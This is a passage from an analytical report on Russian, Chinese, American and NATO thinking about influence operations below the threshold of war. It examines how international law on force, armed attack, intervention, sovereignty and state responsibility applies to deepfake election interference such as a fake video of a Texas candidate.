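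A year later, soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea, and Gerasimov's article began to look like a plan. According to Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018), the British Russia specialist Mark Galeotti posted a translation on his blog in July 2014. Wanting a snappy title, he called it "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War", but warned in the text that it was not a doctrine. Journalists and Western military staffs adopted the title and ignored the warning. Galeotti apologised for the phrase in *Foreign Policy* in March 2018.

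Galeotti explained his objections to the label in Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov Doctrine*. A Russian doctrine is a foundational statement of which wars the country expects to fight and how it plans to win them, and it drives decisions such as which weapons to buy and how many soldiers to recruit. Gerasimov's text was a conference speech that he probably did not write. Galeotti also thought the label did harm because it made ordinary features of modern rivalry look uniquely Russian and let Western governments blame Moscow for discontent that had domestic causes. Worst of all, in his view, it implied a single master plan, when most Russian interference came from individual agents pursuing their own ideas.

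Galeotti also argues that Gerasimov was describing the West, and the examples in Gerasimov's article support him. Gerasimov discussed the Arab Spring and the "colour revolutions", which Russian leaders regard as American campaigns of covert destabilisation. He used Libya in 2011 as his model of a conflict that was not purely military. Foreign powers imposed a no-fly zone and a naval blockade there while private contractors worked with the opposition. He complained that Russia had "only a superficial understanding" of such methods.

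*On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"* (2019), by Ofer Fridman of King's College London, argues that Russia's political leaders had come to believe they could win conflicts without the army, and generals feared for their budgets. Gerasimov therefore aimed the article at those politicians, borrowing his ideas from Chekinov and Bogdanov. In 2016 he insisted that the growth of non-military means made the armed forces more important. Western newspapers reported his 2019 speech to the Academy of Military Sciences as a pitch for information warfare, but he gave that subject one short paragraph and spent far more time on hypersonic missiles, professional soldiers and a force for expeditions like the one in Syria.

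Monaghan (2020), in *How Moscow Understands War and Military Strategy*, found the same emphasis in an article Gerasimov published in 2017. Gerasimov acknowledged that Russian specialists disagreed about whether war could exist without fighting, and that official documents contained no definition of war. He wrote of a "new perception of peace time", in which a state could lose its security and sovereignty without anyone using force against it. He still held that the main characteristic of war is "the fact of armed struggle". By 2019 he was describing non-military measures as separate activities, with their own strategies, which the army should coordinate rather than direct. Monaghan concludes that Western analysts should worry more about a blurred line between attack and defence than between war and peace, because Gerasimov's "active defence" includes neutralising threats before they appear.

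The Carnegie Endowment (2019) disagreed with Galeotti's view that there was nothing to name. It described Gerasimov's ideas as an operational concept for pursuing the multipolar world that former Russian prime minister Yevgeny Primakov had wanted in place of American dominance. But it too warned against treating hybrid tactics as separate from Russian military power.

Gerasimov's examples do describe the West, but that was only part of his purpose. In the same article he wrote that the information space offers "wide asymmetrical possibilities" for weakening an enemy, and he asked military academics to develop a theory of asymmetrical action. He believed that Russia's rivals were already waging undeclared war and wanted Russia to master their methods, which gave it a justification for using them. In his essay, Galeotti described the Kremlin as risk-averse, with no sign of further territorial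 ambition, but Russia invaded Ukraine with a conventional army in February 2022. The invasion strengthens Fridman and Monaghan's earlier argument that Russian generals cared most about armed force.

### China's three warfares

The Chinese Communist Party's People's Liberation Army added the "three warfares" to its political work guidelines in 2003. Public opinion warfare shapes how audiences at home and abroad see a dispute. Psychological warfare targets an opponent's will and judgement, including those of officials who set China policy. Legal warfare uses statutes, treaties and legal argument to make China's actions look lawful and a rival's look unlawful. All three can begin years before a war and might, from Beijing's point of view, make one unnecessary.

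The PLA has special units for influence operations. In a 2013 study, Mark Stokes and Russell Hsiao described one in Fuzhou, across the strait from Taiwan, that ran a commercial radio broadcaster. Such a unit works in peacetime as well as in war.

Hanhijärvi states that China does not separate its information strategies into peacetime and wartime. The footnote cites research on Chinese censorship and a news story about Hong Kong, which is weak support for a claim about military strategy. The way Beijing organised its forces is better evidence. Elsa Kania and John Costello, two American analysts, argued in 2018 that the PLA had created its Strategic Support Force partly so that units for cyber, electronic and psychological operations would not have to reorganise when a war began. Beijing broke up that force in 2024 and divided its work among new ones.

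Chinese theorists have since added the cognitive domain, meaning the perceptions and beliefs of an enemy's soldiers, leaders and public. They treat it as a place to fight, like the sea or the air, and call the work there cognitive domain operations. The idea has appeared in Chinese scholarship since about 2010. Hanhijärvi, following the American analyst Libby Lange, summarizes it as removing the boundaries between war and peacetime and between soldiers and civilians. Of the writers in the four cases, the Chinese theorists come closest to denying that there is a line between peace and conflict.

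AI has a large role in these plans. Since at least 2018, PLA researchers have wanted to use it to write fake social media content, track users' changing moods, and run long campaigns of fake grassroots support. They have also worried that foreign AI tools carry Western "biases". After the information battles that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Chinese writers developed a concept called "algorithmic cognitive warfare". It shifts the effort from flooding a platform with friendly posts to using the platform's recommendation systems to reach particular people, which requires detailed data on each of them.

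Official Chinese texts do set a threshold for physical force. The 2019 defence white paper repeats an old formula, "we will not attack unless we are attacked". The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 likewise lists the conditions under which China would use "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan, such as an act that brings about secession. Both texts rely on a distinction between peaceful and violent methods.

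However, Beijing has left itself room to decide when the condition is met. The English edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook from 2005, distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one. By this reasoning, a foreign government or organisation that violates China's sovereignty has already fired the first political shot, and China may fire the first tactical one. A declaration of independence in Taipei could therefore count as the attack. China's published position treats information work as continuous and sets a threshold for using force, but another party's political act can cross that threshold.

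### The American competition continuum

In June 2019 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff bluntly rejected a divide between peace and war in a doctrine note, *Competition Continuum*. "Rather than a world either at peace or at war", it describes lasting competition through a mixture of cooperation, competition below armed conflict, and armed conflict. Two countries can be in more than one of these relationships at once. For example, American and Russian crews have kept flying to the International Space Station together while their governments expelled each other's diplomats. Competition below armed conflict covers rivals whose interests clash but who don't want to fight, which is nearly the same as Congress's later definition of the gray zone.

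Russia's 2016 doctrine contains nothing so direct. Clingendael, a Dutch foreign policy institute, argues that Western governments have "cast a mirror image" of their own concepts onto Russian military thinking, and the American note makes that easy to believe. The Joint Chiefs kept armed conflict as a separate category but rejected the habit of treating everything short of it as peace, a time when the armed forces train and wait.

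In its 2018 cyber strategy, the US Defense Department promised to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, inside foreign networks, even when that activity falls below the level of armed conflict. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations online, called its version "persistent engagement". The same year, Congress authorised military cyber operations against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran if any of them conducted a systematic campaign of attacks in cyberspace, and it named attempts to influence American elections as an example. The law therefore allows a military response in cyberspace to election interference even without a prior armed attack.

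Cyber Command soon used the new approach against an influence operation. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, it cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind the Russian troll accounts of 2016. The *Washington Post* reported the operation a few months later, and President Trump confirmed it in 2020.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set out the theory behind persistent engagement in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Goldman and Harknett had both worked with Cyber Command, so the book partly defends a policy they had helped to shape. The book's argument starts from nuclear weapons. No state can reliably stop a nuclear attack, so each relies on threatening retaliation, which succeeds when no attack occurs.

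Computer networks, by contrast, connect rivals all the time, and every new program or update can open a new weakness, so an attacker always has something to try. Most intruders don't need to coerce anyone. They steal designs, copy databases or take up a position in a network, and the gains add up until the balance of power shifts. Threatening to retaliate after an armed attack doesn't deter them, because they never intend to commit one. The three authors conclude that a state has to continually find weaknesses before its rivals do and disrupt their operations as they develop.

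The theory still depends on the line between peace and armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett describe an "agreed competition", a tacit understanding that states may constantly exploit each other's networks as long as the effects stay below those of an armed attack. In their account, this constant contact is safe because all states recognise that limit.

Jason Healey of Columbia University questioned that confidence in 2019. A forward defender has to break into foreign networks, and their owners can't easily tell an intruder who wants to stop an operation from one who is preparing an attack. More contact might teach rivals where the limits are, or it might provoke them, and Healey thought the United States should measure which effect it was having. The record so far favours Fischerkeller and his colleagues, since years of intrusions by all sides have not started a war, though nobody knows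 how much of that is luck.

Their theory also fits influence operations less neatly than it fits hacking. Cyber Command could take the Internet Research Agency offline because it had an office and an internet connection. Somebody posting a deepfake on X exploits no flaw in the software, because the platform is working as its owners designed it.

### NATO and Article 5

NATO has had to address the same problem under Article 5 of its 1949 treaty, which treats an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America as an attack on all of them. Each ally must then help with whatever action it thinks necessary. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

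At their Warsaw summit in 2016, NATO leaders announced that they could also invoke Article 5 over hybrid warfare, a mixture of military and non-military methods that may include disinformation, cyber attacks and irregular forces. In 2021 they accepted that a series of cyber attacks might together amount to an armed attack. In the 2022 Strategic Concept, NATO's main policy document, they wrote that "the Euro-Atlantic area is not at peace" and that hybrid operations "could reach the level of armed attack".

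These statements did not change the legal threshold for collective defence, which is still an armed attack. NATO governments warned that a hybrid campaign might amount to one, but left that judgement to the North Atlantic Council, where every ally must agree. They have never said how much disinformation would be enough, or whether disinformation alone could ever qualify. They are deliberately vague, because Moscow would know from a published limit how far it could go. As a result, nobody outside the Council can predict its decision, and 32 governments with different views of Russia might not reach one.

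NATO's work on cognitive warfare makes the decision harder still. Aspenia Online's *The expansion of cognitive warfare, and how to cope with it* reports that participants at a June 2026 conference of NATO military college heads discussed the human mind as a battlespace. It also describes a shift from reacting to such threats towards building resilience in whole societies beforehand. EU Cyber Direct's *Cognitive resilience and the expanding risk perimeter*, which draws on a 2025 report by NATO's chief scientist, suggests that if cognitive warfare works through sustained engagement "rather than discrete incidents", existing defences would have to account for the long preparation. Article 5 does not easily cover that preparation, because the Council votes on an attack and a campaign like the one against Talarico has no clear date.

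For now, NATO staffs study cognitive warfare and train for it, but allied governments have attached no obligations to it. They respond to influence operations mostly at the national level, through exposure, sanctions, education and the occasional expulsion.

### Do these states still see the line?

The best evidence that Russia distinguishes between peace and war is its restraint toward NATO countries. After February 2022 it fired missiles at Ukrainian cities, but against Ukraine's NATO suppliers it relied on hacking, deepfakes and sabotage. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham, and Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence. Those attacks came dangerously close to open war. But the depots in Poland that handled weapons for Ukraine were far better military targets than commercial parcels, and in the first three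 years of the war Russia launched no missile strike against them. A government that saw no difference between peace and war would have had little reason to hold back.

An operator's secrecy is not strong evidence that it fears punishment. A fake American voter persuades people only while they believe she is real, so an operator would hide its identity even if no army or court could punish the deception.

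The restraint also doesn't show that Russia or China thinks conduct below the threshold is wrong. Aukia and Kubica argue in *Russia and China as hybrid threat actors* that a shared sense of grievance and of their own exceptional status gives both governments legitimacy for "coercive, sub-threshold measures" abroad. If so, officials in Moscow and Beijing respect the threshold because they expect retaliation for crossing it, and they feel entitled to do what they safely can below it.

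Doctrine may not drive these operations. Kamusella warns that an operation's consistency with Russian doctrine does not prove who ran it or why, and the organisations involved give more reason for doubt. According to Hanhijärvi, Spamouflage, the Chinese network that has impersonated American voters, has operated under the guidance of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The three warfares, by contrast, are army doctrine. Hanhijärvi also traces Russia's Matryoshka operation to a contractor, the Social Design Agency, and describes many rival bodies whose efforts overlap and sometimes conflict. Leaked documents show that Russian operators count Western press coverage as a "metric of success", so a contractor who needs to renew a contract has reason to seek headlines regardless of military doctrine.

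The ambitions in these doctrines also exceed the operators' abilities. Hanhijärvi finds that Russian operators mostly use AI tools from the open market because Russia cannot put significant resources into its own. China has far stronger technology, yet AI has not transformed how its influence networks operate. PLA articles on algorithmic warfare would lead a reader to expect something more sophisticated than the fake news anchors and memes these networks have used.

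The clearest link between a policy text and an influence operation is the 2019 Pentagon order that cleared the way for the campaign against Chinese vaccines. Reuters could trace that link because former officials talked about it. Comparable Russian or Chinese orders may well exist, but no one has published them.

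## When does international law treat an influence operation as unlawful?

International law forbids very few influence operations. A state that deceives foreign voters under a false name probably breaks no rule, because the rules that might apply require physical damage, an intrusion or coercion. Coercion is the vaguest of the three, so lawyers who want to outlaw these operations have mostly tried to broaden its definition.

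### The Tallinn Manuals

Much of the legal debate refers to the two Tallinn Manuals, both directed by Michael Schmitt. They began in 2009, when CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, invited an independent group of experts to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare (Schmitt, 2017). The first manual, published in 2013, covered the most severe operations, those that amount to a use of force, justify self-defence or take place during an armed conflict. The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), added the ordinary incidents that states face in peacetime. Nineteen lawyers wrote its 154 rules and a commentary on each that records where they disagreed. Influence operations come up mostly in the peacetime material.

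Neither edition of the Tallinn Manual is a treaty. According to CCDCOE, the second edition represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. But the International Court of Justice has never decided a case about a cyber operation, so governments had little else to work from when they wrote their own positions, and several adopted parts of the manual's reasoning.

A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is in preparation. CCDCOE has asked experts around the world to suggest changes to reflect what states have since done and said. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (June 2025) reported that two of its lawyers had written on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Lawyers discussing CCDCOE's 2026 conference still cited the 2017 text.

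### Scoring a fake video as a use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force but does not define it, and Pobjie notes in *Prohibited Force* that international law has never clearly settled what the phrase covers. Under Rule 69 of the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The commentary lists eight factors that the experts expected governments to weigh when making this comparison, and it leaves the list open to additions. The table applies these factors to the fake Talarico video of October 2026.

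| Factor | What a government would ask | The Talarico video |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly did it harm people, property or vital national interests? | Low. It damaged a reputation and perhaps a campaign |
| Immediacy | How quickly did the effects arrive? | Medium. Chatbots repeated the claim within a day, but any lost votes came over the next two weeks |
| Directness | How short is the chain from the act to the harm? | Low. Viewers had to see the video, believe it and vote differently |
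| Invasiveness | How far did it get into protected systems? | Low. Somebody opened an account on a public platform |
| Measurability | Can the victim count the effects? | Low. X counted views, but nobody can count lost votes |
| Military character | Was it connected with a military operation? | Low. Researchers link Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence, but the video supported no military operation |
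| State involvement | How closely was a state involved? | Probably high, though the US government had not publicly named Russia |
| Presumptive legality | Does international law generally permit this kind of act? | Yes. No general rule forbids propaganda |

Only state involvement clearly suggests that the video was a use of force, and it can't decide the matter alone, since an ambassador's speech involves the state even more directly. The experts gave the most weight to severity. Physical harm that is more than trivial is enough by itself to make an operation a use of force, but the video caused no physical harm. The experts also agreed that non-destructive psychological operations intended only to undermine confidence in a government or an economy are not uses of force.

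American lawyers reach the same result by looking at consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) lists the US examples of force, which are causing a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam above a populated area, and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control. By this reasoning, a deepfake could be part of a use of force if an operator cloned a controller's voice and talked two aircraft into a collision. The deaths would make it a use of force even though the weapon was speech. A false accusation against a candidate would not qualify because it has no comparable result.

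The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, part of an online collection of worked cases that CCDCOE runs with partners, reports that France and the Netherlands accept that an operation without physical effects may qualify as a use of force. They would consider how serious and far-reaching the consequences were, whether the instigator was military, how deep the intrusion went and what the target was. The Dutch had a severe financial or economic shock in mind. A Russian military unit's role in the Texas video would weigh somewhat toward a use of force, but the operation involved no intrusion and had no demonstrable serious consequences.

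### Can small acts add up to an armed attack?

Some lawyers argue that a state should be able to judge a hostile campaign as a whole, an approach they call the accumulation of events. If this argument is accepted, a series of acts that are each too small to count as an armed attack could together amount to one and permit self-defence.

The International Court of Justice has left room for the argument that several smaller incidents can together amount to an armed attack, but it has never decided a case on that basis. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the Court considered whether several cross-border incursions might amount to an armed attack "singly or collectively", and found that it had too little information to say. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, it concluded that a series of incidents involving American ships was not grave enough, even taken together.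 The Tallinn experts accepted the argument where one originator, or several acting in concert, carried out the incidents, the incidents are related, and their combined scale and effects reach the level of an armed attack. France took a similar view in 2019, and NATO applied the same reasoning to a series of cyber attacks in a 2021 statement.

The argument for judging small incidents together works for sabotage because physical damage adds up, so ten small fires can destroy as much as one large one. A thousand fake videos that cause no physical damage individually also cause none together, so a government would have to add up something else, such as lost trust or lost votes. It could not measure either, or separate the foreign share from the effect of domestic politics.

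The requirement of a common originator is harder to meet. EEAS could not attribute most of the incidents it studied in 2025, and rival bodies carry out Russia's influence work. A victim could prove that many hostile posts had appeared and still be unable to show that they belonged to one campaign.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, which is difficult to assess when the attack is a stream of posts with no obvious end. Governments have reason to be careful about counting posts as an armed attack. If enough posts could add up to one, Manila or Beijing could have claimed a right to respond with force to the US military's fake Filipino accounts.

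### Attacks during a war

The law of armed conflict uses the word "attack" differently. Once a war has begun, an attack is a single act of violence against the adversary, and it requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh civilian losses and take precautions. Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

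Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, found lawyers still arguing about that definition at the 2026 meeting of CyCon, CCDCOE's annual conference. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), he sets out four positions that have some support. The strictest requires physical injury or damage. A slightly wider view includes a loss of function serious enough to require replacing physical parts. A third includes any operation that disables a system, and the widest includes the corruption or destruction of data. Ukraine recently endorsed a combination of the first two.

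Liivoja explains that the question has lasted so long partly because the definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose drafters could hardly have foreseen how valuable digital data would become. Treaty reform is also unrealistic for now, so the law has to develop through military guidance, national legislation and public statements, which are inconsistent with one another.

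None of the four positions would cover propaganda, because it leaves a system's data and functions intact. The Tallinn experts considered a false tweet, sent to panic civilians, that a deadly and highly contagious disease was spreading. They concluded that it would not breach the wartime rule against terrorising a population, because it was neither an attack nor a threat of one. A state may therefore lie to enemy civilians on a large scale, even in war.

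### The Nicaragua test of intervention

Non-intervention is a more promising basis for a complaint because a state can breach it without violence. Rule 66 forbids a state from intervening, by cyber or other means, in another state's internal or external affairs.

Governments once described the non-intervention rule very broadly. Ossoff (2021) recounts in *Hacking the Domaine Réservé* that developing countries used the rule as a rallying cry against the superpowers, and that no provision of the UN Charter expressly applies it to individual states. The best-known version is in the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted unanimously in 1970. It condemned armed intervention "and all other forms of interference" against a state's political, economic and cultural elements. Read literally, those words would make the Talarico video unlawful, along with much of what embassies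 do.

The International Court of Justice narrowed the rule against intervention in 1986. The United States had funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that a prohibited intervention must concern a matter a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy, and added: "Intervention is wrongful when it uses methods of coercion". It found that American support for the contras broke the rule, and it did not ask whether the rebels had come close to winning.

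An election is plainly a matter for the state that holds it, so an influence operation against one meets the first condition. The dispute is over coercion, which the Court did not define. Officials agree about the clearest cases. *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare* (Wheatley, 2019) quotes the US State Department's legal adviser in 2016 and Britain's attorney general in 2018, who both regarded manipulating another country's election results as a breach, though neither said the same about manipulating its voters.

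Calls to revolt are an exception. Wheatley traces this exception to the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that inviting another ruler's subjects to rebel violates the law of nations. A state breaks this rule by making the call, whether or not anybody acts on it. It is one of the few conduct rules for political speech between states, and an operator can avoid breaking it by telling people how to vote instead of to rise up.

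### How much should coercion cover?

On the traditional, narrow reading, coercion means pressure on a government's will, as when one state demands something and threatens harm if the other refuses. Deception falls outside this reading because a government can't give in to an operation it doesn't know about. The Tallinn experts distinguished coercion from persuasion, criticism, public diplomacy and propaganda, but they disagreed about a hypothetical case in which one state secretly changes the electronic vote count in another. Most called this a prohibited intervention, while a few thought it could not be one unless the victim knew about the operation.

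Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, argues that this difficulty comes from treating two kinds of coercion, extortion and control, as one. A state commits extortion when it imposes or threatens costs to change another government's decisions. It exercises control when it takes away the other state's ability to carry out its own choices, for example by hacking a vote count. Control is coercive even if nobody in the victim state notices it.

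Milanovic's distinction resolves the hacking case but does little to resolve the propaganda case, because deceived voters still vote and officials still count the votes correctly. There is a stronger case that false messages about the date of an election are unlawful, because they could keep people from voting at all, and a government that cannot hold a proper vote has lost control of its own election.

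Wheatley goes further and identifies three ways one person can coerce another: threats, physical compulsion and psychological domination, which act on the will, the body and the mind respectively. For the third, he draws on the idea of brainwashing and on English criminal law, which has punished controlling or coercive behaviour in intimate relationships since 2015. The British government's guidance describes that offence as a purposeful pattern over time, so a single incident is not enough.

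He then tests the idea on a case that closely resembles the Texas one. A foreign intelligence agency wants President Jones to lose an election, so it releases a convincing fake video of Jones committing unlawful sexual acts. Wheatley concludes that this is manipulation, not coercion, because the voters can still decide for themselves, even if on false information. On his account, the Talarico video alone was not an unlawful intervention.

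Wheatley would, however, call a sustained campaign coercive if a reasonable observer concluded that the foreign state was trying to destroy the population's capacity to make a meaningful political choice, whether or not it succeeded. Repetition therefore matters here, though it doesn't for an armed attack, and a victim could present the Texas video as one item in a pattern.

Proving the objective would still be difficult. Wheatley concedes that it is almost impossible for an outside power to control what people hear in another country, though he thinks social media make it easier. He also describes the objective in two ways. In one sentence, the foreign state need only want to ruin the target's capacity to decide. In another, it must want the population to reach a particular conclusion. An operation like the one Representative Himes described, which aimed just to make Americans feel "chaos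 and anarchy", would meet only the first description.

In the Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* (2024), Ido Kilovaty of the University of Arkansas says he thinks lawyers should stop stretching the word "coercion". He proposes that significant disruption of a political process, or manipulation that deprives a state of its free choice, should be enough to count as unlawful intervention. He says the present test misses methods such as deepfakes and messages targeted at voters' personalities. He admits that somebody would have to decide how much disruption or manipulation is too much.

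These proposals would affect ordinary politics as well as covert operations. The table lists their likely consequences, and its last row contains the 1970 declaration's wording.

| Reading of the rule | Ordinary diplomacy | Foreign broadcasting | Campaigning in another state's election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Lawful, unless a demand comes with a serious threat | Lawful | Lawful, even with forged videos |
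| Milanovic: extortion or control | Much the same as the narrow reading | Lawful | Lawful, unless it stops people voting or alters the count |
| Wheatley: will, body or mind | Lawful without threats | Lawful, except as part of a sustained campaign to destroy voters' capacity to choose | One forgery is lawful; a sustained campaign of falsehoods may not be |
| Kilovaty: disruption or manipulation | Mostly lawful, though deceptive lobbying becomes doubtful | Honest news is lawful; slanted coverage is open to challenge | Covert deception is unlawful above a level still to be set |
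| No coercion requirement | Open to challenge whenever it touches domestic politics | Open to challenge | Unlawful, even as an open endorsement |

Barack Obama's visit to London in April 2016 shows how the rows differ. He urged the British to vote against leaving the European Union and warned that leaving would put them at the "back of the queue" for a trade deal. Wheatley has no doubt that this was interference in British politics. Obama stated a preferred result and a consequence for choosing otherwise, so on the extortion model his warning looks more like coercion than the Talarico video does. The best defense is that the United States was free to refuse a trade deal and Obama was openly describing its policy. That defense might not help him if the law did not require coercion.

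The effect on foreign broadcasting is the greater worry for democracies. Russia and China already describe Western news services as tools of destabilisation, and a ban on manipulation without a precise limit would give them a legal argument against the BBC's Persian or Russian services. Wheatley's exemption for factual news would help, but each government would claim the right to decide what is factual. Kilovaty's proposal therefore seems too loose as it stands. It might become workable if states limited it to concealed identity and forged evidence, because broadcasters operating under their own names would then be safe.

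Milanovic surveyed governments' positions in 2023 and found that none had argued for abandoning the word "coercion."

### Is sovereignty a rule that propaganda can break?

Some lawyers have looked to Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 for a way around the coercion requirement. The rule forbids a state to violate another's sovereignty through cyber operations. The manual mentions several kinds of violation, including sending agents onto the other state's territory, causing damage or a loss of function there, and interfering with or taking over an inherently governmental function such as running an election.

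Britain denies that sovereignty is itself a rule that cyber operations can break. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that he was not persuaded one could derive a specific prohibition from the general principle of sovereignty, and later British statements have kept to that view. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was not enough consistent state practice to show that customary law forbids cyber operations in another country without its consent. The Dutch government, by contrast, told its parliament in 2019 that countries may not conduct cyber operations that violate another country's sovereignty. Germany, Canada, Finland, Japan and others also treat sovereignty as a rule. France takes one of the strictest positions, that any unauthorised penetration of French systems may be a breach.

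Both sides rely on cases from before the internet, and Wheatley's *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning* sets out their arguments. Supporters of the rule cite the 1949 Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping its waters for mines. They also cite the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960 and Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires the same year. Opponents answer that the court cases involved a substantial military presence or control of territory, and so offer little guidance on remote access to a computer. Wheatley thinks a rule follows from the nature of statehood but is narrower than the manual's version. It would forbid operations by agents inside the target state and remote operations that usurp a governmental function,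 but not remote operations that merely interfere with one.

The choice between these views matters a great deal for hacking but very little for propaganda. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Election interference* applies the strong form of the rule to a hypothetical series of operations by one state's intelligence service against another state's election. It concludes that tampering with the ballot-counting system violates sovereignty and that blocking the electoral commission's website may do so. Stealing a candidate's emails is a violation if the thieves were physically in the country. Spreading unverifiable stories through suspicious accounts does not violate sovereignty, and neither does buying misleading advertisements under a false name. It also finds no prohibited intervention in the leaked emails, the stories or the advertisements.

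These distinctions depend on territory and machinery, so they produce odd results when applied to speech. If a Russian intelligence officer had flown to San Antonio and posted the Talarico video from a hotel room, the United States could reasonably have argued that Russia had violated its sovereignty. Posting the same video to the same audience from Moscow is probably lawful.

### Who answers for a proxy?

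These rules apply to states, but private companies and individuals run many influence operations. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, set out the usual tests for when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its army, police and intelligence services, even when an officer exceeds orders. It is responsible for the conduct of private people if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own.

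The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and had helped to choose their targets, but the Court held that this did not make it responsible for the atrocities they committed. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the atrocities occurred. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but the Court declined in 2007 to use it for state responsibility. The Tallinn experts also relied on effective control.

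Whether Russia is responsible for an influence operation depends on who carried it out. If officers of Russian military intelligence ran the Storm-1516 account, Russia is responsible, and there is no need to show that it controlled them. For a contractor such as the Social Design Agency, responsibility would depend on whether the Russian state instructed it to carry out the particular operation, which a leaked contract or task list might prove. Russia is not responsible for a "state-aligned" channel that repeats Moscow's line out of conviction, even if Moscow finds the channel useful.

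A state can be responsible for supporting a group without being responsible for everything the group does. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for supporting the contras but not for the atrocities they committed. A government that paid a troll farm could likewise be in breach if the campaign it funded was coercive, but not if it was lawful propaganda.

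A victim state also needs evidence that another state was responsible. Graphika attributed the Texas video to Storm-1516, but a government would still have to connect that network to the Russian state. The victim doesn't have to publish its proof, but if it takes countermeasures against the wrong country, it breaks the law itself.

Some governments would instead rely on due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Britain and the United States doubt that this duty is binding in cyberspace. The duty also offers little help with influence operations, because the victim state has to identify a right that the operation violated.

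### How far had governments agreed by 2026?

In October 2026, Khotcholava counted only 37 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, that had published positions on international law in cyberspace (*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). The African Union and the European Union have also each issued a joint position, which covers many more governments in less detail.

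NATO's members have the fullest record of published positions on the law of cyber operations. A paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that 17 of the 32 allies had issued their own positions by early 2026 and that ten more were covered only by the EU's declaration of November 2024. The other five, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, had published no position.

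NATO allies all accept that existing international law applies, and none wants a new treaty. They judge force by its effects, and many would consider severe economic harm. They also agree that election interference can be a prohibited intervention, and repeatedly cite cyber tampering as an example. They still disagree about sovereignty and due diligence, and the United States is nearly alone in treating every use of force as an armed attack. Kasper and Veersalu warn that a government's silence on a point does not mean it agrees. The disagreement is wider outside NATO. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, record that Russia, China, Iran and Cuba were among the states that pressed for new binding rules in the UN talks.

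A few governments have said that disinformation, not only tampering, could count as intervention. Germany's 2021 paper describes a state that uses online falsehoods to incite riots or civil strife and so seriously disrupts an election. Poland wrote in 2022 that a large, targeted disinformation campaign might qualify, especially if it led to civil unrest. New Zealand's example, from December 2020, is a prolonged and coordinated disinformation operation that significantly undermines a state's public health efforts during a pandemic. The Pentagon was then running a secret campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines that closely fits this description, though it is difficult to prove how much harm it did.

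Iran takes the broadest position. Its armed forces declared in 2020 that "engineering the public opinions" on the eve of an election could be a gross intervention, though Iranian operatives invented journalists to influence Americans before the 2026 midterms. The declaration described such conduct as intervention, not force, and no NATO ally treats persuasion alone as force either. Russia's 2011 military document defines information war sweepingly, but it also reserves self-defence for a crisis that involves military force.

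Most governments that treat disinformation as potentially unlawful require a serious consequence, such as riots, a disrupted election or a damaged vaccination programme. The Talarico video led to no unrest, Texans voted on schedule, and the man accused in it won.

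## Why does an agreement triggered by attacks miss influence operations?

An agreement triggered by attacks misses influence operations because the sponsor decides how large each operation is and can keep every one below the threshold. No newer agreement on AI has closed this gap, although diplomats drafted most of them after chatbots had become common. Existing agreements and those under discussion concern weapons, military decisions or the training of very large models. A state could honour all of them while running a campaign like the one against Talarico.

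### Where AI agreements draw their lines

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 as a set of non-binding promises. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed its ten measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Russia and China had not. Most of the measures concern care and competence. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, quote one that calls for AI systems whose data sources and design procedures defence staff can audit.

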